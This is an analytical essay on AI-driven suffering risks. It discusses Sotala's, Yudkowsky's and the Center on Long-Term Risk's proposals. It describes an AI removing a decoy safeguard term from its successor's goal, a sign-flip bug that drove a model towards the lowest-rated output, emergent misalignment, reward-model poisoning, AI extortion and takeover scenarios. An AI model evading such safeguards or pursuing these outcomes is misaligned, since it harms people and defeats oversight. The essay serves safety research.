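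The paper's argument does not support its abstract. The paper lists plausible routes to an s-risk, which shows that one could happen, but comparing its probability with that of extinction requires at least a rough figure for each, and the paper gives neither. Some of the routes suggest that extinction is more likely. An indifferent superintelligence might well kill everyone whether or not its workers suffer, while an s-risk also requires that the workers can suffer and that their suffering is useful.

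Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that such an AI takes over and kills everyone, that nothing else threatens extinction, and that one takeover in ten also leads to astronomical suffering. Takeovers then contribute 0.2 × 0.1 = 2 percentage points to the probability of an s-risk. For an s-risk to be as likely as extinction, the other 18 points have to come from the 80 per cent of futures without a takeover, so 0.18 / 0.8 = 22.5 per cent of those must contain astronomical suffering. These numbers are invented, but they show that the abstract's claim depends on a high chance of disaster in futures that humanity survives. The paper offers historical analogies and possible mechanisms for such disasters, but this part of the claim needs more support.

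The abstract also combines a claim about severity with a claim about probability, but the two claims fit different outcomes. On most moral views, a pan-generational net suffering outcome would be worse than extinction. An astronomical suffering outcome is much easier to reach, but many people would prefer it to extinction. Showing that the first is severe and the second is fairly likely doesn't show that either one matches extinction in both severity and probability.

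In *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017) argues that the worst outcomes should be rare because a fate worse than death requires an AI that specifically aims for or identifies terrible states of the world. Most simple goals would lead an AI to rearrange the universe in a way that "merely kills us", and far fewer would lead to endless torment. Yudkowsky still wants designers to stay far away from such goals because the outcome would be so bad.

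This is a good argument against deliberate cruelty arising by chance, but it applies much less to suffering as a by-product. An AI whose only goal is to make paperclips could build paperclip makers that suffer without having to identify suffering. Language models also acquire their traits from human writing, which is full of cruelty, rather than by a random draw from all simple goals. The experiments with insecure code suggest that a small amount of further training can bring out some of that cruelty. Deliberate cruelty may therefore be more likely in these systems than Yudkowsky's argument implies, although nobody has measured how much more likely.

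The institute behind the 2017 paper has since become more cautious. In its 2023 guide, the Center on Long-Term Risk judges the worst s-risks "much less likely" than human extinction, but gives no number. It mentions two general reasons for doubt: there is no direct evidence of such catastrophes, and most intelligent agents have reasons to shape the future for purposes other than suffering. But it also expects technology to make powerful agents more able to cause suffering whenever they have an incentive to. In its persona agenda, it writes that "no specific path to catastrophe stands out as particularly likely". This is a much weaker claim than the abstract's, but Sotala's second condition required only a reasonable probability, and a risk less likely than extinction could still meet it.

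## What could be done to prevent it

Sotala's third condition for working on a risk was that the work could make the bad outcome less likely or less severe. The proposals he gave Perry ranged from ordinary alignment research to the study of Buddhist meditation.

### Aligning the AI

Sotala started with the alignment research that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and others were already doing to prevent extinction. Hardly anyone wants astronomical suffering, so an AI that shares human values should avoid causing it. Sotala and Gloor also argue that an aligned superintelligence should try to become a singleton, so that it can stop everyone else from causing such suffering.

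Prevention also depends partly on politics. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Sotala mentioned Bostrom's worry about "global turbulence", a crisis in which cooperation breaks down, and warned against arms races. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, a race between AI developers would be especially bad for s-risks because a safeguard against a rare disaster doesn't make an AI any better at its everyday work, so a developer in a hurry has little reason to add one.

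The Center has since come to doubt that alignment is the right remedy. Its 2023 guide states that solving alignment "does not appear to be sufficient or necessary" for preventing s-risks from AI. Many people care little about digital minds, so an aligned AI might spread life across the galaxy without much concern for them. It might also obey a sadistic dictator. And attempts at alignment can end in a near miss, where the AI treats suffering as very important but gets something about it badly wrong.

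Alignment research could increase the risk of astronomical suffering if it turns complete misses into near misses. In a made-up example, a project has a 50 per cent chance of getting its AI's values right, a 45 per cent chance of missing completely and a 5 per cent chance of a near miss. Astronomical suffering follows from 2 per cent of complete misses, 10 per cent of near misses and no successes, so the risk is 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4 per cent. Better research then cuts the chance of a complete miss to 35 per cent. If all ten points become successes, the risk falls to 0.7 + 0.5 = 1.2 per cent. If half of them become near misses, it rises to 0.7 + 1.0 = 1.7 per cent. Sotala and Gloor had themselves described this danger, which they called flawed realization, so their confidence in general alignment work is a little surprising.

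Alignment may not be necessary to prevent astronomical suffering, because an AI can have the wrong values without causing it. Designers might only have to steer the AI away from spite and destructive conflicts, which could be easier than teaching it everything people care about. But an AI like this might still kill everyone, so most people would want alignment as well.

### A goal to fall back on

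Sotala also thought it might be easier to build an AI that only avoids the worst outcomes than one that gets all of humanity's values right. He and Gloor suggest fail-safe methods, which would make the outcome as good as possible if control over the AI fails. The AI might be designed to give people more time to work on alignment, or it might have a fallback goal.

An AI could be given a simple fallback goal along with a more ambitious one, such as building a flourishing civilization. It would switch to the fallback if its pursuit of the ambitious goal failed certain safety criteria. For example, an AI that had absorbed the Victorian objection to anaesthesia might plan a utopia in which childbirth is agony. If the criteria included a limit on severe pain, this plan would fail them, and the AI would switch to a modest goal, such as protecting Earth and leaving the rest of the universe alone.

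Sotala and Gloor expect it to be hard to find criteria that people with different values can accept, and to make sure that the fallback starts when it should. A limit on pain works only if we can detect pain in minds very unlike ours. If the AI checks whether its own main goal has failed, whatever corrupted that goal may also have corrupted the check.

Sotala and Gloor warn against making the reduction of suffering an AI's fallback goal in a world with several superintelligences, though it seems the obvious choice. An AI with that goal would be easy to extort, which would give its rivals a reason to cause suffering. If it had no other goal, it could also achieve this one by killing everyone, as in Smart's objection to negative utilitarianism. A fallback goal of shutting down safely would give a blackmailer nothing to threaten, but it would leave the world to whichever AIs were still running.

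### One sign away from the worst

Yudkowsky wants designers to keep an AI's design far from any design that would produce a fate worse than death. Suppose a function V scores every possible future by human values, with +100 for a wonderful future, 0 for a universe of paperclips and −100 for endless torture. An AI that maximizes V will aim for the wonderful future, but if an error reverses the sign, it will maximize −V, which scores endless torture at +100. A blackmailer could also use V to find the most effective threat, which is the future with the lowest score.

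Designers could make the AI score something harmless as worse than torture. Suppose its original utility function, V, scores torture at −100. The designers pick something nobody would otherwise make, such as a piece of paper with one particular long number on it, and add a term W that scores it at −1,000. The AI then maximizes U = V + W. If a cosmic ray flips the sign of U, torture scores +100 but the paper scores +1,000, so the AI fills the universe with paper, which is no worse than filling it with paperclips. Blackmailers would also threaten to make the paper instead of threatening torture.

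A capable AI can undo this safeguard by redesigning itself or building successors. Maximizing U includes preventing the paper from existing. The paper would exist only because of a flipped sign or a threat, and both depend on W. The AI can therefore prevent it by leaving W out of its successor's goal, which again puts the successor one error away from maximizing −V. Yudkowsky considers using a decoy event that would happen even if W were deleted. The AI would need an easy way to prevent that event, or it would put all its effort into doing so and neglect V.

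His deeper solution is never to give an early AI a complete representation of human values, especially of what people dislike more than death. The AI would carry out limited tasks and avoid every large effect that its operators had not approved, so it would avoid terrible effects without needing a description of which ones are worst. If its goal were reversed, it might still kill everyone, but it would not specifically aim for torture.

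A sign error of this kind happened at OpenAI. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Daniel Ziegler and colleagues trained a language model to continue text in ways people liked. Human labellers compared continuations, and a separate reward model learned from their choices to give each continuation a score *r*. Training pushed the language model towards a high value of *r* − *βK*, where *K* measures how far its writing has drifted from its original, natural style and *β* sets the size of the penalty for drifting.

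While reorganizing their code, the researchers introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. That alone would have produced gibberish, because −*r* + *βK* rewards the model for drifting away from natural language. The bug also flipped the sign of the penalty, which made the penalty work correctly again, so the model maximized −*r* − *βK*. As a result, it wrote fluent English optimized for the lowest possible ratings. The labellers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, and the model soon produced nothing else, even from innocent openings. The researchers were asleep and noticed only after training had finished. They suggested giving labellers a way to stop training, like the cord that Toyota's workers can pull to stop the production line.

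The accident did no lasting harm, and anyone who read the output would have spotted it, but it shows that a detailed record of what people hate can become an AI's target by mistake. Yudkowsky's principle might have limited the damage. He accepts that an AI could learn from human labels if the labellers put death and everything worse than death under the same label, "bad". A reversed AI would then have no preference between killing people and torturing them, and killing them is usually easier. If OpenAI's labellers had given all unacceptable text the same rating, the reversed training would not have favoured obscenity over other bad writing.

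The full remedy does not suit today's language models, because they learn from human writing and their designers can hardly keep them from learning what people consider worse than death. Designers can still choose what training rewards. Using one label for all bad outcomes would keep some of that knowledge out of the reward model, but the AI would then learn nothing about how to choose the less bad of two bad outcomes.

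Preferences can also reverse without a coding error. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), researchers trained an advanced reward model on 1,000 harmful preference pairs from one subject area, and its preferences reversed in seven other areas.

Inoculation prompting is more practical for language models. The Center on Long-Term Risk lists a 2025 paper on it by Daniel Tan and colleagues. When training data contains an unwanted trait, they add an instruction that asks for that trait, then remove it after training. The instruction makes the trait less surprising, so training is less likely to change the model's general character. In one test, the training answers were all in Spanish and in capital letters. A model trained with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" learned to use capitals but still answered in English once the instruction was removed. The method also reduced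 the broad misalignment that comes from training on insecure code. However, Kajetan Dymkiewicz and colleagues found in 2026 that prompts similar to the original instruction can still bring the trait out.

### Can a mind work without suffering?

Sotala's other proposals concerned suffering itself. If every mind that humanity sends into space is incapable of suffering, a large class of s-risks disappears. Pearce has argued that such minds could run on "gradients of bliss", feeling a drop from great happiness to slightly less happiness instead of pain. On a scale where anything below zero is suffering, a fall from +10 to +6 carries as much information as a fall from +2 to −2. The idea would fail if a state feels bad simply because it is worse than the one before, since the fall to +6 would then hurt too.

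Perry asked whether minds like this are possible. Sotala pointed out that some people seem constantly happy and hardly suffer at all. He also thought pain and suffering could be separated. On his account, pain is an attention signal that brings something into consciousness, and suffering is not wanting to be aware of it. A runner may welcome aching muscles as proof of effort. Someone who has lost a loved one suffers when she cannot keep the loss out of her mind and does not want to know about it. Sotala said that after meditating he sometimes felt as much pain as ever but suffered considerably less.

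Because he expected some listeners to distrust Buddhist theories, he also described pain asymbolia, a condition in which people recognize the sensation of pain but do not find it unpleasant. It can follow a brain injury or certain pain medication. This is better evidence than one man's meditation, since these people did not train themselves to expect the result. But it shows only that someone can feel pain without minding it. Workers that don't suffer would also have to avoid damage, and patients' reports of their feelings don't show whether they still protect themselves from injury. If not minding pain makes people careless, an AI that wanted careful workers would have a reason to make them find pain unpleasant.

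Sotala contrasted his view with that of Tomasik, who thinks any negative feedback may involve some suffering. If so, no system could learn from its mistakes without suffering at least slightly, and Pearce's minds would be impossible. Designers could at best keep the feedback rare or mild. Sotala was more optimistic, but admitted that he had no rigorous argument and simply found his own view more intuitive. The disagreement greatly affects how much suffering AI might cause. Sotala and Gloor note that the simpler the programs that can suffer, the more likely an indifferent AI is to create them in large numbers. If suffering instead requires a particular kind of self-model, as the philosopher Thomas Metzinger has suggested, suffering subroutines may be less common. Sotala and Gloor therefore recommend research into what suffering is, in brains and in algorithms.

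Sotala took up the question again in a December 2025 essay, *How I stopped being sure LLMs are just making up their internal experience*. He used to think that large language models (LLMs) made up any feelings they described, because they had learned to talk that way from human writing. There was good evidence for this. When researchers at Anthropic asked one of the company's Claude models how it had added two numbers, it described the method children learn in school, but its internal workings showed that it had used a different one.

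Another Anthropic experiment helped change his mind. Researchers asked Claude Opus 4.1 which word came to mind after a sentence about a crooked painting, then edited the conversation so that its answer was "bread". When they asked whether it had meant to say that, the model normally called it an accident. But if they added the thought of bread to its earlier internal activity, it sometimes claimed that the answer was intentional and made up an absurd reason for having thought of bread. Its reports therefore depended partly on a record of its earlier processing.

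Sotala now leans towards thinking that language models have functional feelings, meaning internal states that match their reports and play roughly the role that feelings play in people. A model that stops writing a love scene and reports discomfort may have an internal state that made it stop. He leaves open whether such a state feels like anything, and if it doesn't, there may be no suffering. Asking the models can't settle this, because some have learned from human writing to claim feelings and companies have trained others to deny them. A safety criterion for a fallback goal would therefore need a better test of suffering than a model's self-reports.

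### Bargaining without the worst threats

Another proposal would work even if nobody found such a test. Sotala and Gloor suggested research in game theory to deal with extortion, and the Center on Long-Term Risk has made one result of such work, safe Pareto improvements, a priority. A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. Anthony DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026) defines a safe Pareto improvement as a change to the way agents bargain that makes all of them better off whatever their original strategies were.

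In DiGiovanni's example, two AIs, A and B, negotiate over the values of a more powerful successor. A will demand a 50 per cent share no matter what. B will demand 80 per cent and trigger a doomsday device if A refuses. The demands add up to 130 per cent, so the device goes off. Each side then loses 100, an invented figure.

Now both AIs adopt a new rule. Each makes the same demand as before, but if the demands clash and the other side has the same rule, they fight for control without doomsday devices. If the other side doesn't have the rule, each AI acts as it originally planned. If each side loses only 10 in the limited fight, both are better off by 90, and they don't have to agree on what would be fair.

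The two sides could also simulate a war and accept the result, but if the simulated soldiers could suffer, the AIs would be committing mind crime. Another option is a surrogate goal, an idea that the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* traces to unpublished work by Caspar Oesterheld in 2016. An AI that cares about suffering could build a successor that still hates suffering but hates something else, say a certain meaningless pattern, slightly more. Blackmailers would then do better to threaten it with the pattern, and nobody would get hurt if they carried out the threat. The idea resembles Yudkowsky's decoy, but the AI has a reason to adopt it because it draws threats away from what the AI originally cared about.

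These schemes can fail. If B loses only 10 in a clash instead of 100, it might raise its demand from 80 to 90 per cent, which would make clashes more likely. So A should agree only if it can verify that B is demanding no more than it would have without the scheme. The two AIs might also disagree about which substitute for war to use, or their developers might accidentally rule the schemes out. DiGiovanni imagines a company that forbids its AI from changing its own values without human approval. If a war then killed every human, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal.

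DiGiovanni thinks advanced AIs will probably use safe Pareto improvements anyway, so the work matters only if people or early AIs would otherwise have ruled them out. So far, support for these methods comes mainly from game theory and relies on assumptions that researchers are still trying to relax. The Center on Long-Term Risk began drafting policies for AI companies in 2025 and planned to turn them into practical requests in 2026. It has also been studying when promoting safe Pareto improvements might undermine them.

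### Can anyone foresee the effects?

Any of these proposals might do harm in ways nobody can predict. The Center on Long-Term Risk warns that even teaching people to care about digital minds could backfire, because a civilization that values such minds may create many more of them, some of them miserable. Philosophers call this problem cluelessness. We may know so little about the distant effects of our actions that we cannot tell whether those actions are good or bad overall.

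The Center's 2023 guide answers that we may not have to predict the distant future. If the first powerful AI locks in its goals, we only have to influence what happens before then for the effects to last. We wouldn't have to predict as far ahead, but we would still have to know which locked-in future would contain less suffering. The guide admits that this may be very hard.

*Bracketing Cluelessness*, a 2025 paper listed on the Center on Long-Term Risk's research page, takes the problem further by defending the common-sense idea that we should set aside, or bracket, the consequences we are clueless about and decide based on the rest. DiGiovanni and the Center's former director, Jesse Clifton, wrote it with two other researchers.

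A donor might have to choose between paying for pain relief for 1,000 patients and paying for a campaign about how AIs bargain. The campaign could affect 10^16 future minds, but she can estimate its average effect only as somewhere between harming 1 per cent of them and helping 1 per cent, or −10^14 to +10^14 minds. That range is so much larger than 1,000 patients that she can't tell which option is better. If she brackets the future minds, only the patients remain, and she should pay for the pain relief.

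The researchers develop two versions of this rule. One sets aside each individual for whom we are clueless about what would be best. The other identifies the largest groups of individuals about whom we are not clueless. The main objection is that both can rank options in a circle, with A better than B, B better than C and C better than A. The researchers reply that this would not lead someone into trades that leave her worse off, provided the rule is suitably extended to series of choices. They conclude that bracketing favours helping people in the near term over trying to shape the distant future.

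This is a serious problem for s-risk research, and some of the people who raise it do that research themselves. It affects some of Sotala's proposals more than others. He told Perry that learning how to put human brains into states with little suffering would be "hugely valuable already", whatever it did for the distant future. Someone who brackets everything she is clueless about could still fund that work to help people alive today. She would find it much harder to justify safe Pareto improvements, whose main benefits depend on conflicts between AIs that do not exist yet.
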